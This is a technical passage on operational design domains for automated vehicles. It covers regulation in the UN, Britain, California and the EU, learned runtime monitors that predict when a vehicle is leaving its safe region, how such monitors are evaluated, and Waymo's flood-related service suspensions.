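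Guidance on applying the UN rules is still a draft and may be adopted in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, proposes an amendment to clarify that the values of ODD attributes can depend on one another. This matters for conditional rules, such as a speed limit that falls as rain increases.

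In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise self-driving vehicles. Before authorising a vehicle, the government must find that it can drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances its maker intends. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act requires safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

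California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The manufacturer chooses the intended ODD. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires it to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain" before it can apply to deploy light vehicles. For heavy trucks, the total is a million miles. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that up to 400,000 of these may come from other places with a comparable ODD.

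The mileage is weak evidence for a pointwise limit on the failure rate. If a light vehicle completes 50,000 miles without a failure, its average failure rate is below one in about 17,000 miles with 95% confidence. If those miles are spread evenly over 50 cells, each cell has only 1,000 miles, and the bound within any one cell is one failure in about 330 miles.

European aviation guidance comes closest to accepting an inferred domain. Torens and colleagues explain that the regulator, EASA, uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system operates and "ODD" for those in which the machine-learning component operates. They add that training data or validation performance may limit the ODD, so it can be smaller than the operational domain. If a detector tests poorly at night, a developer could therefore exclude night flights from its ODD, and the aircraft could still fly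 at night without it. This is easier when a pilot or another system can take over the detector's task than in a driverless car that depends on its cameras.

### When an update moves the boundary

An update can enlarge the learned region and still make the approved domain unsafe. Suppose the approved rules allow speeds up to 70 km/h in rain up to 15 mm/h, and up to 30 km/h in rain up to 35 mm/h. After retraining, the learned speed limit is 110 km/h minus 2.4 km/h for each mm/h of rain. The region is about 3% larger because the vehicle performs better in rain below 25 mm/h. In heavier rain it performs worse, and at 35 mm/h it is now reliable only up to 26 km/h, so the second rule's 30 km/h limit is now a false inclusion.

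The team could have left a margin by setting the limits at 65 and 25 km/h instead of 70 and 30. The domain would then have remained inside the new region, but it would originally have kept about 61% of the old region instead of 69%.

In the EU, the description of the ODD in the application becomes part of the approval, so a manufacturer can't widen the domain through a software update alone. The general vehicle approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, requires the manufacturer to report changes to the approved particulars, and the authority decides whether new tests are needed. If an update changes a component's function in a way that matters for the regulation, the manufacturer must change the software identification. Changes to sensors or their installation always require notification and further assessment. For automated parking, the operating manual must include a process for assessing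 planned changes to the ODD.

Other authorities have ways to respond to a change. California requires permit modifications for various operational or technical changes, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Police there have also been able to issue notices of alleged traffic violations since July 2026, and manufacturers must respond within 72 hours, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains. Such notices could reveal failures that an update has introduced. The British government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. In European aviation, a change to a certified design is major if it appreciably affects characteristics such as reliability or operation, so a wider ODD for a safety-relevant component would probably be major.

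These procedures suit a manufacturer that wants a wider domain better than one whose vehicle has become worse inside its existing domain. In the rain example, the declared limits stay the same after the update, so the authority can't see the problem from the ODD description. The manufacturer has to discover it by testing the new version. The Dutch proposal is meant to avoid new approvals for model updates, so its safety would depend heavily on how well manufacturers do this testing.

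A short list of rules makes retesting easier. If more rain and more speed always make driving harder, then when the learned region shrinks, the first conditions it loses from each rule are the highest speed in the heaviest rain. The team can therefore start by retesting 70 km/h in 15 mm/h of rain and 30 km/h in 35 mm/h.

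## Learning a monitor that tells when the vehicle is leaving the region

A vehicle can follow an approved rule, such as 70 km/h in rain up to 15 mm/h, only if it can measure the rain. Other conditions, such as the friction of the road or the position of a pedestrian behind a van, are harder to check. A simulator contains exact values for both, so a region estimated in simulation can depend on them, but a real vehicle has only its sensor readings. Its runtime monitor has to predict from those readings whether the vehicle is about to leave the region.

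Practitioners interviewed for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) had trouble finding suitable conditions for a monitor to check. They did not know how a model's confidence related to its correctness. Four had no access to the model's inner workings, so they could not analyse how it might fail. A team in this position can still learn a monitor from simulated failures.

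### From simulated runs to a decision tree

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe how to do this with VerifAI, an open-source toolkit.

1. Engineers specify the possible conditions and how often each occurs. The program simulates runs drawn from them and checks each run against a requirement for the whole system. As Cheng and colleagues note, this requirement can refer to events that the system itself cannot observe.
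2. The program keeps only the signals that the vehicle could observe and trust on the road. It can also compute new signals from them, such as the recent change in heading.
3. It cuts each run into short windows of equal length. A window can start at any moment, so the monitor does not depend on how the run began.
4. It labels each window by whether the requirement fails a set number of steps later. This prediction horizon should give the vehicle enough time to respond.
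5. It resolves conflicts between windows that have identical signals but different labels.
6. It fits a decision tree that predicts the label from the signals.

Labels conflict because the remaining signals do not determine the outcome. Suppose 200 windows all show moderate rain and a steady 60 km/h, and the requirement fails after 10 of them. Labeling all 200 as failures is cautious, but then 190 of the 200 alarms will be false. Torfah and colleagues also suggest averaging a numerical result, such as the margin by which each run met or missed the requirement.

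If the program leaves the conflict in the data, an ordinary tree raises no alarm for these 200 windows, because no alarm is correct for 95% of them. Engineers can make the tree more cautious by weighting each missed failure w times as heavily as a false alarm. The tree then raises an alarm wherever the failure rate exceeds 1/(1 + w). With w = 30, this threshold is about 3.2%, so the tree raises an alarm for these windows, whose failure rate is 5%.

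A learned tree makes some mistakes even on its training data. Methods that reproduce every recorded outcome work poorly with noisy data and many signals. In an aircraft example, Torfah and colleagues used coarse levels for the hour, clouds, rain, starting position and skid marks, and still counted 6,144 possible combinations of signals at a single moment, but they had 500 simulations. With enough data, a learned tree will probably be close to the best possible tree of its kind, but only for runs that resemble the simulated ones.

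### Shadows and skid marks on a runway

The aircraft example uses TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the runway's centreline. A controller steers by that estimate. The aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 2.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there. Torfah and colleagues used a prediction horizon of 5 time steps and labelled a window as safe if the requirement held in at least 8 of the 10 steps after the horizon, so that brief deviations did not make a window unsafe.

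The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, when the aircraft's shadow misled the network. It raised far fewer on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow. An earlier manual analysis had found the same weakness, and retraining the network on images from those hours had removed it.

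Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers. Black skid marks covered the white centreline there, and none of the monitor's signals indicated them. Torfah and colleagues added a signal for skid marks and lengthened the window from 1 step to 10. After 10 steps on skid marks, the new monitor raised an alarm and switched to a safe controller, a simple stand-in for a human pilot, which steered the aircraft back to the centre. Once the aircraft had passed the marks, the monitor switched back to TaxiNet. Torfah and colleagues show only example runs and don't report rates of missed failures or false alarms.

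A missing attribute limits any monitor, however much data it learns from. Suppose 10% of windows contain skid marks, and the requirement fails after 80% of those and 1% of the others. If all the other signals are the same in every window, a monitor that can't detect skid marks can do no better than raise alarms at random.

| Monitor | Windows with an alarm | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| No skid-mark signal, never raises an alarm | 0% | 0% |
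| No skid-mark signal, random alarms | 50% | 50% |
| No skid-mark signal, always raises an alarm | 100% | 100% |
| Skid-mark signal | 10% | 90% |

The first three monitors lack information rather than computing power, so a more flexible model would not help. The team has to add a signal for the missing attribute or find one that reveals it indirectly. For example, repeated steering corrections might indicate skid marks. A real aircraft would need a runway map or a separate detector to supply the skid-mark signal, and any errors in that source would carry over to the monitor.

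### Retraining on the monitor's mistakes

In 2022, Torfah and other colleagues applied a later version of the method to automated driving. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) explains how the method refines the monitor with counterexamples. Engineers install the first monitor in the simulated vehicle and run new simulations. They collect the windows in which the monitor missed a failure or raised a false alarm, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and fit a new tree. They repeat this until the monitor is good enough or stops improving.

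This version also uses a strict definition of the ODD, which includes a sequence of signals only if no possible continuation over the prediction horizon violates the requirement. This means that t is zero in p(x) ≤ t. Cluitmans points out that a monitor would then have to raise an alarm even if only 0.1% of continuations ended in a violation, and that a vehicle might reasonably drive on at such a low risk.

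Cluitmans tested a variation of the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a parked one. The monitor used the distances from the two front corners to the parked car, how fast those distances were changing, and the steering angle. It used 5 time steps of this data to predict collisions 10 steps, or one second, ahead. The car braked after an alarm. Training ran for 50 rounds, each of which added 2,000 simulated runs.

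In the simplest scenario, the monitor also received a signal for whether both cars were in the same lane, which determined whether they would collide. The tree needed only one split, and no collisions occurred. In the second scenario, without that signal, the collision rate fell to almost zero after about 20 rounds, when the tree suddenly grew by about 70 nodes. All the collisions in this scenario happened when the alarm was late or missing, so braking prevented a collision whenever the alarm came in time.

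In the third scenario, the car pulled out from a parking space behind the parked car. There were few collisions, but in some later rounds the monitor raised an alarm in nearly every run. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting and considers the early monitors better overall. Further refinement can make a monitor worse, so a team should compare the versions on new runs instead of keeping the last one.

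Braking also makes the counterexamples harder to label. If the car stops after an alarm and no collision follows, the alarm may have been false or it may have prevented a crash. Labelling every such alarm as false would train the next monitor to miss real danger. In simulation, engineers can avoid the problem by recording alarms without letting the car respond to them.

### Combining monitors and choosing controllers

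A single tree may perform poorly because of the particular runs in its training data. In 2023 work that Cluitmans also describes, Torfah and colleagues trained several trees and combined their decisions. One method takes a majority vote, and another chooses the action with the least estimated risk.

If each of 11 trees independently misses 20% of failures, a majority vote misses only about 1.2%, because at least six trees must miss the same failure. But trees that use the same signals also miss some of the same failures. If 15% of failures do not affect those signals, voting cannot reliably catch them.

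Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, use a monitor to choose among several learned controllers. For each controller c, the monitor estimates the probability of a violation as

1 / (1 + exp(−θ_c · ξ))

where ξ lists the current conditions and θ_c holds the weights learned for that controller. During training, the program repeatedly picks conditions and a controller, runs the simulation, and updates the weights according to whether a violation occurred. On the road, the monitor selects the controller with the lowest estimated probability. If it can trust none of them, it switches to a verified fail-safe controller.

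Choosing a model to suit the conditions can enlarge the operating domain. If one lane-keeping network is reliable in clear weather and another in rain, a vehicle that chooses correctly can drive in both, whereas averaging their steering commands might make it unreliable in both. In two simulated driving scenarios, the method improved safety and performance compared with methods that ignored the conditions.

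Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the monitor's choice can be than the best available one, but the proof assumes that the formula describes the true probabilities. With the hour as its only input, the formula cannot represent a network that fails around noon but works in the morning and evening. The monitor also uses only current conditions, so it cannot detect when the vehicle has spent 10 consecutive steps on skid marks. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues leave monitors with memory to future work.

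### Degraded images and forecasts

Simulating a whole vehicle takes a lot of work. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) instead degraded the inputs to a single model. They applied all 25 combinations of five haze levels and five blur levels to 4,110 images of speed-limit signs, then measured a sign classifier's accuracy on each combination.

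| Accuracy of the sign classifier | Combinations | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | 15 | Normal driving |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Lower top speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Stop or hand over to a person |

A second network learned to predict the response from the image alone, and was right for 92% of test images. Always predicting "normal driving" would have been right for 60%. The test may overstate the monitor's accuracy, because the random split could put differently degraded copies of the same photograph in both the training and the test data. The test also gave every combination equal weight, although dense haze is rare on most roads.

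This monitor estimates how good the current image is, whereas the aircraft monitor predicts whether the whole system will soon violate a requirement. A vehicle may misread a sign in a blurred image without being in danger, and a classifier that is 70% accurate still misreads up to three signs in ten during "normal driving". Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds strongly affect how many risky outputs the monitor misses. They suggest that the monitor warn only after several high-risk images in a row.

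*Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) forecasts a safety measurement, such as the distance from the centre of the lane, instead of a yes-or-no label. The model takes the recent history of the system and its surroundings and predicts a range of future values. Suppose the limit is 2.5 metres, the median forecast for three seconds ahead is 1.9 metres, and the 95th percentile is 2.7 metres. A monitor that uses the median raises no alarm, while one that uses the 95th percentile does. Engineers can therefore make the monitor more cautious by choosing a higher percentile, without retraining it, whereas a weighted tree has to be refitted.

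Sharifi compared several forecasting networks on a taxiing aircraft and a simulated car. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed for time series, predicted imminent violations most accurately, and its computing time and memory use were acceptable. The method does not need access to the inside of the learned component, which is useful because, as *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) notes, many developers of autonomous systems use components from other companies.

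### Monitoring with noisy sensors

Even a well-chosen signal can sometimes give a wrong reading. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model to account for this. The model contains the possible true states of the world, the probability of moving from each state to the next, and the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The monitor uses a series of readings to calculate how probable each true state is, then uses those probabilities to calculate the risk of a violation within the horizon.

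Suppose the gap to the car ahead is short 10% of the time. The sensor reports "long" for 90% of long gaps but also for 20% of short ones. After the reading "long", the probability of a short gap is

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 2.4%

If the risk of a violation is 50% with a short gap and 1% with a long one, the total risk is about 2.2%, so a monitor with a 3% threshold raises no alarm.

The 10% figure is an estimate, however. Skurka and colleagues replace the model's probabilities of starting in or moving to each state with ranges, which narrow as data accumulate. The monitor then uses the values in those ranges that give the highest risk. If short gaps could make up between 5% and 20% of cases, the highest risk is 3.6% and the monitor raises an alarm.

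In a simulation of two robots, a monitor with single estimated probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the observed sequences, while the monitor with probability ranges almost never did. Skurka and colleagues also compared the monitor with ranges to two monitors that learned directly from data, without a model of the hidden states, and both were less accurate.

When some tests were repeated with part of the system's state withheld from the learning program, the monitors were generally less accurate, and in one case even the monitor with ranges substantially underestimated the risk. The ranges allow for error in the estimated probabilities, but they do not protect against a variable missing from the model.

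The method is also hard to scale to driving. Engineers must list the possible states and transitions in advance. With 10,760 states, none of the monitors came close to the ideal one, and an example with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. A model with five attributes at ten levels each would have 100,000 states.

### Slowing down, switching controllers or stopping

The mildest response to an alarm is to restrict what the vehicle may do. In 2018, Colwell and colleagues proposed a safety concept that restricts the ODD while the vehicle drives. For example, a vehicle approved for at most 30 km/h in rain above 15 mm/h can slow down when the rain gets that heavy and continue its trip. If a left-facing sensor fails, the vehicle might stop changing lanes to the left. Cluitmans reports that Colwell and colleagues also concluded that an ODD must be executable, so that engineers can build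 monitors from it.

If the learned controller is no longer reliable at any speed, the vehicle can switch to a simpler one. In the Simplex architecture, which Torfah and colleagues used for the aircraft, a decision module chooses between a high-performing controller and a verified safe one. The module should switch back when conditions improve, but with a single threshold of 35 mm/h, it would switch constantly if the rain fluctuated around that limit. The team can avoid this by switching back only once the rain has fallen below, say, 30 mm/h.

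*Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) describes two options for when no controller can continue the trip safely. A human can intervene, either from inside the vehicle or remotely, or the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which protects people but may end the trip. During the manoeuvre, the vehicle may have to break a less important rule, for example by parking in a no-parking zone.

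The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, usually a standstill in a place where the risk of a crash is low. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* explains that this matters because a safety case limited to the ODD is valid only if the vehicle has a way to stay inside the ODD throughout its operation. It also argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, because different faults leave the vehicle with different abilities. A vehicle that can still change lanes might stop in a lay-by, while one that has lost its side sensors might have to stop in its own lane, where another car could hit it from behind.

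Each response needs a different amount of warning. A car that would hit an obstacle in T seconds at its current speed v can stop in time if T is at least v/(2a), where a is its braking deceleration. At 8 metres per second squared, and ignoring any delay, the one-second horizon in Cluitmans's experiments gives enough warning at speeds up to about 58 km/h. At 108 km/h the car needs 1.9 seconds. If a person needs ten seconds to take over, the monitor must predict the exit at least ten seconds ahead, which is much harder.

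The fallback also has to work in the conditions that triggered it. A vehicle that leaves the motorway in heavy rain may still depend on its camera to find the hard shoulder. If it needs two minutes to reach a safe place, and the rain can increase by 2.5 mm/h each minute, it should begin the manoeuvre when the rain reaches 30 mm/h, so that it stops before the rain exceeds the 35 mm/h limit.

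## Measuring the monitor by missed exits, false alarms and lost availability

A monitor that ends the trip when rain reaches 30 mm/h will sometimes stop the vehicle for a shower that never reaches the 35 mm/h limit. It will also start some manoeuvres too late because the rain increases faster than expected. Four measures describe its performance. A missed exit is a departure from the domain that the monitor does not report in time. A false alarm is a report made when the vehicle is inside the domain and would have stayed there. Warning time is the time between the first alarm and the vehicle crossing the domain boundary. Availability is the share of wanted driving time during which the ADS is permitted to drive.

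Because slowing down takes less warning than reaching a safe place, testers have to fix the vehicle's response before they count missed exits.

Evaluators also have to choose between counting minutes and counting exits. Suppose a vehicle spends 100 minutes outside its domain, in 20 exits of five minutes each, and the monitor fails to flag five of those minutes. If the five minutes make up one exit, the monitor missed that exit completely and caught the other 19. If they are the first minutes of five different exits, the monitor caught all 20 exits but flagged five of them a minute late.

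### When exits are rare

Suppose one minute in 1,000 is an exit, and treat each such minute as a separate exit. The monitor catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it produces these results:

| | Exit | No exit |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one in a one-hour trip would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. If each false alarm took 20 minutes to resolve, false alarms alone would use up a sixth of the time when driving is wanted.

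Accuracy hides this problem. The monitor is right in 99.0% of minutes, but a monitor that never raises an alarm is right in 99.9%.

The area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) doesn't show it either. The curve plots the share of exits caught against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area equals the chance that a random exit gets a higher score than a random ordinary minute. Joining this monitor's one known point to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The area would be the same if exits were a hundred times rarer, although almost every alarm would then be false.

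Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends on how common exits are. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) summarises precision over all thresholds. A monitor that guesses at random has a PR-AUC of about 0.001, the share of minutes that are exits. To make half its alarms real while catching 95% of exits, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. False alarms would then interrupt between 5% and 6% of one-hour trips.

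False alarms are rarely independent, because the conditions that cause them usually last a while. If the 999 false minutes came in blocks of ten, they would interrupt about 7% of one-hour trips instead of 45%. A team should therefore report the share of trips interrupted as well as the false-alarm rate per minute.

Rare exits also make the catch rate hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of exits, a team needs 59 independent exits without a miss. At one exit per 1,000 minutes, that takes about 980 hours of driving.

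### Scoring the monitor together with the vehicle

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that compare a system with its monitor, the same system without it, and a system whose model makes no errors:

- Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes.
- Residual hazard is the hazard that remains with the monitor in place.
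- Availability cost is the performance that the system loses because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. The results depend on what testers count as a hazard and as lost performance, as Guerin and colleagues showed in the CARLA simulator. They ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and an emergency braking system used a camera model to detect them. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detections appeared implausibly.

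| What testers counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the camera model | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first standard, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors and rarely intervened unnecessarily, but by the second it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. The car did not start again after an emergency stop, so one false alarm early in a run eliminated the rest of that run's driving time.

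A monitor can make a system less safe. In another experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone, and its monitor could reject candidates. Guerin and colleagues found that the monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each candidate separately, but about a third when they scored the zone where the drone finally landed. Rejecting a good zone sometimes left only worse ones, and in some cases the drone was less safe with the monitor than without it.

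Testers can obtain such figures for a vehicle by replaying the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, a method that *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes. They then count the accidents the monitor prevented and the times it intervened needlessly.

Combining monitors increases the safety gain but also reduces availability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested a runway detector that made errors on about 20% of images. Three monitors together checked for conditions outside the ODD, unfamiliar inputs and inputs outside the model's scope. They rejected about half of the images that caused errors, with a loss of availability of about 0.3. If that loss is the share of all images rejected needlessly, then out of 100 images the monitors rejected 10 bad ones and 30 good ones. Rejecting 40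 images at random would have removed about eight bad ones. The error rate among the 60 images the monitors accepted would be about 17%, only slightly below the original 20%.

### Three different events to count as an exit

The calculations so far assume that testers know when an exit happened, but leaving the written domain, leaving the competence region and failing are three different events.

A monitor's counts of missed exits and false alarms depend on what testers count as an exit. If a domain permits 30 km/h in rain up to 35 mm/h, and the competence region around it extends to 40 mm/h, a vehicle driving at 20 km/h in rain of 36 mm/h has left the written domain but not the competence region. Suppose the limit on failure probability is 0.001 per trip, and the vehicle makes 1,000 trips in conditions where the probability is 0.002. It is outside the competence region on every trip but fails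 on only about two. A monitor that raises an alarm on all 1,000 trips is right every time if testers count departures from the competence region, but has about 998 false alarms if they count failures. A failure under permitted conditions is not a missed exit, because even a good domain allows some failures.

The monitor is easiest to check against the written operational design domain (ODD). *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument for automated trucks that leave their ODD. The argument requires separate evidence that the truck measures the conditions correctly, recognises the exit and carries out the minimal risk manoeuvre. The paper suggests tracking how often trucks in service fail to detect snowfall. An operator could calculate this rate by comparing the trucks' readings with those from weather stations.

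Weather station records don't show whether a perception model was right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) notes that operators without true labels use changes in the data as a proxy for performance. This proxy has the same weakness as unfamiliarity scores. Departures from the competence region are even harder to label, because they depend on a probability that testers can only estimate from many runs under similar conditions.

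Most benchmarks avoid the difficulty by counting failures, so they measure how well a monitor predicts crashes or errors. A monitor that predicts these well may still miss exits that end without harm.

### Benchmark results on driving tasks

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a monitor on the internal features of three driving models. It predicts whether, within the next two seconds, the simulated car will crash, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor for Apollo that predicts collisions within three seconds from the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules. For *EvoEye*, the table gives the results of the monitor's initial version. "Danger frames" are the moments within two or three seconds of a failure.

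| Test | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Danger frames flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer (Liang and colleagues) | 0.833 | 0.261 | 30% |
| UniAD (Liang and colleagues) | 0.868 | 0.339 | 44% |
| VAD (Liang and colleagues) | 0.853 | 0.320 | 56% |
| Apollo, motorway cut-in (*EvoEye*) | 0.774 | 0.219 | 49% |
| Apollo, intersection (*EvoEye*) | 0.918 | 0.718 | 65% |

The intersection result looks best partly because danger was common there. The car crashed in 75% of the test runs, and danger frames made up 15% of all frames. At the 5% setting, 71% of the flagged frames were danger frames. If only one frame in 1,000 were dangerous and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 1.3%.

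A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a monitor that checks 20 frames per second, because it means one falsely flagged frame per second on average. In the motorway test, where runs lasted about 22 seconds on average, the Apollo monitor warned of all 25 collisions, but its precision implies that it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 collision-free runs. With a 1% false-alarm target and a requirement of three flagged frames in a row, it still raised an alarm in 19 of the 50 collision-free runs and warned of only 16 of the 25 collisions.

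Counting a failure as detected if there was at least one alarm before it favours monitors that raise alarms at random. A monitor that flagged 5% of frames at random and independently would flag at least one of the 40 frames before a failure 87% of the time. Liang and colleagues' monitor warned of only 50% to 73% of failures by this measure, although it ranked frames far better than chance. In the Apollo tests, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of distance rules, appeared to detect three motorway collisions, but all of its alarms fell outside the three-second window.

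At the intersection, a simple time-to-collision rule warned of every collision, but typically only 1.1 seconds ahead. Ignoring delays, that is enough to brake to a stop from about 63 km/h. The learned monitor warned of 98 of the 99 collisions, with a median warning time of 2.8 seconds.

These figures come from simulation. *BATON* (2026) uses recordings of real driving to test predictions of when control will pass between a driver and an automated system. At one false alarm per hour, the best models caught 28%, 7% and 2% of events in its three tests, with a prediction horizon of only three seconds. Not all of these events are exits, since a driver may take over for convenience, but passengers might accept that false-alarm rate.

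### Thresholds that shift and shortcuts that inflate scores

A threshold chosen on one set of data can produce a different false-alarm rate on another. Liang and colleagues used the test routes themselves to choose the thresholds behind the figures in the table. When they fixed the thresholds in advance and tested on new routes, false-alarm rates ranged from 2.7% to 6.4%. The shift was much larger in *RESCUE* (2026), which tested monitors for robots whose models turn images and instructions into actions. One monitor with a 5% target had a false-alarm rate of 26.5%.

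*RESCUE* also found that a monitor could identify failures by the length of the run, because all 262 failures in its data reached the time limit of 220 steps. One monitor counts the steps since the robot last made progress. Correcting for run length lowered its ROC-AUC from 0.979 to 0.637, and its alarms tended to come too late for a stop to save much time.

A random monitor is a useful check on such scores. Salvi and colleagues compared several monitors on images from inside their inferred domain. For detecting missed objects, a random monitor had a safety gain of 0.202 and an availability cost of 0.236. A decision tree did about the same, with a safety gain of 0.193 and an availability cost of 0.206. Their own fuzzy monitor had an availability cost of only 0.014, but a safety gain of only 0.018.

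The comparison changed when Salvi and colleagues counted only misses that could cause a crash with a stopped car. A neural network had the highest safety gain, but its availability cost was 0.77. The published figures imply that it caught about 11 of 13 hazardous images, while rejecting 77% of images at random would have caught about ten. The fuzzy monitor caught none. They say its gain was low because the domain already excludes unreliable conditions, leaving little room for improvement. With so few hazardous images, the test can't show whether any of these monitors would be useful in traffic.

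### Flooded roads and suspended services

Robotaxi operators provide some evidence from real roads. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the US road safety regulator's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), the car detected water that might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems.

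The car had detected the danger but did not stop when it should have. A test that counted only alarms would have recorded this as a success. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the domain the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

A month later, on 20 May, another unoccupied car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Either the new restrictions did not cover that road at that time, or the car drove there despite them.

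Two Waymo suspensions in the San Francisco area in November 2026 show the difference that warning time makes. On 18 November, several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but paused the service only at around 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). On 23 November, Waymo suspended service from 4 a.m. because of forecasts of severe storms and very high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

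Waymo had problems with construction zones as well as flooding. In May, it suspended all its US motorway routes while it updated its software for construction zones, Quartz (2026) reported. In November, California temporarily banned Waymo's cars from motorways after several incidents, including one in which three driverless cars entered an active construction zone. Waymo told ABC News that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

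These reports don't contain enough information to calculate availability or a missed-exit rate. They give dates and places, but not the total hours lost to weather or the number of flooded roads that cars correctly avoided. Missed exits are also more likely than false alarms to make the news, because a car in floodwater attracts more attention than one that stayed parked for a storm that never came.

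Even the total number of hours lost could understate the loss to passengers. A service that closed for five days a year would lose 1.4% of its hours, but if demand on those days were twice the average, because people avoid walking in storms, it would lose 2.7% of the trips people wanted.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of each mistake

Let M be the expected harm from continuing through an exit, S the expected harm from stopping, and p the probability that the vehicle is about to leave its domain. Driving on has an expected cost of p × M, so the vehicle should stop if

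p > S/M

For a small S, this is almost the same as the rule for a weighted decision tree, with w = M/S.

Suppose that one missed exit in 50 leads to a crash, and that crashes caused by missed exits and by stops are equally severe. On a quiet street, one stop in 10,000 causes a crash, so the vehicle should stop if p is above 0.5%. On a busy motorway, where the vehicle would have to stop in its lane, one stop in 500 causes a crash, so the threshold is 10%. The table applies these risks to 100,000 minutes with 100 exits and compares the original monitor with a less sensitive setting.

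| Monitor | Expected crashes, quiet street | Expected crashes, motorway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Catches 95% of exits, 1% false alarms | 0.21 | 2.29 |
| Catches 80% of exits, 0.1% false alarms | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The more sensitive setting is better on the street, but on the motorway it causes more crashes than it prevents, so the two places need different thresholds. The team could instead lower S, for example by having the vehicle slow down first or continue to a lay-by. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research by Lee and colleagues, which found that the timing of the manoeuvre and the way the vehicle stops affect safety after a fault.

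S and M are hard to estimate, so a team should check whether its choice of threshold changes when either is several times larger or smaller. S should also include the value of lost trips, although the team may prefer to report that value separately so that readers can see how much safety the operator is trading for convenience.

The formula also treats each stop as a separate event, but a whole fleet can stop for the same reason. In December 2025, a power outage disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped during rides and that videos showed several in the middle of the street. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights. Other drivers can usually pass one stopped car, but dozens can block the routes that ambulances need, so the harm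 per stop rises with the number of cars that stop together.

An operator that suspends service before a storm avoids most of this harm, because its cars are already parked. It can therefore act on a much lower probability of flooding than a car in traffic should. If the forecast is wrong, the main harm is that passengers could not take their trips.
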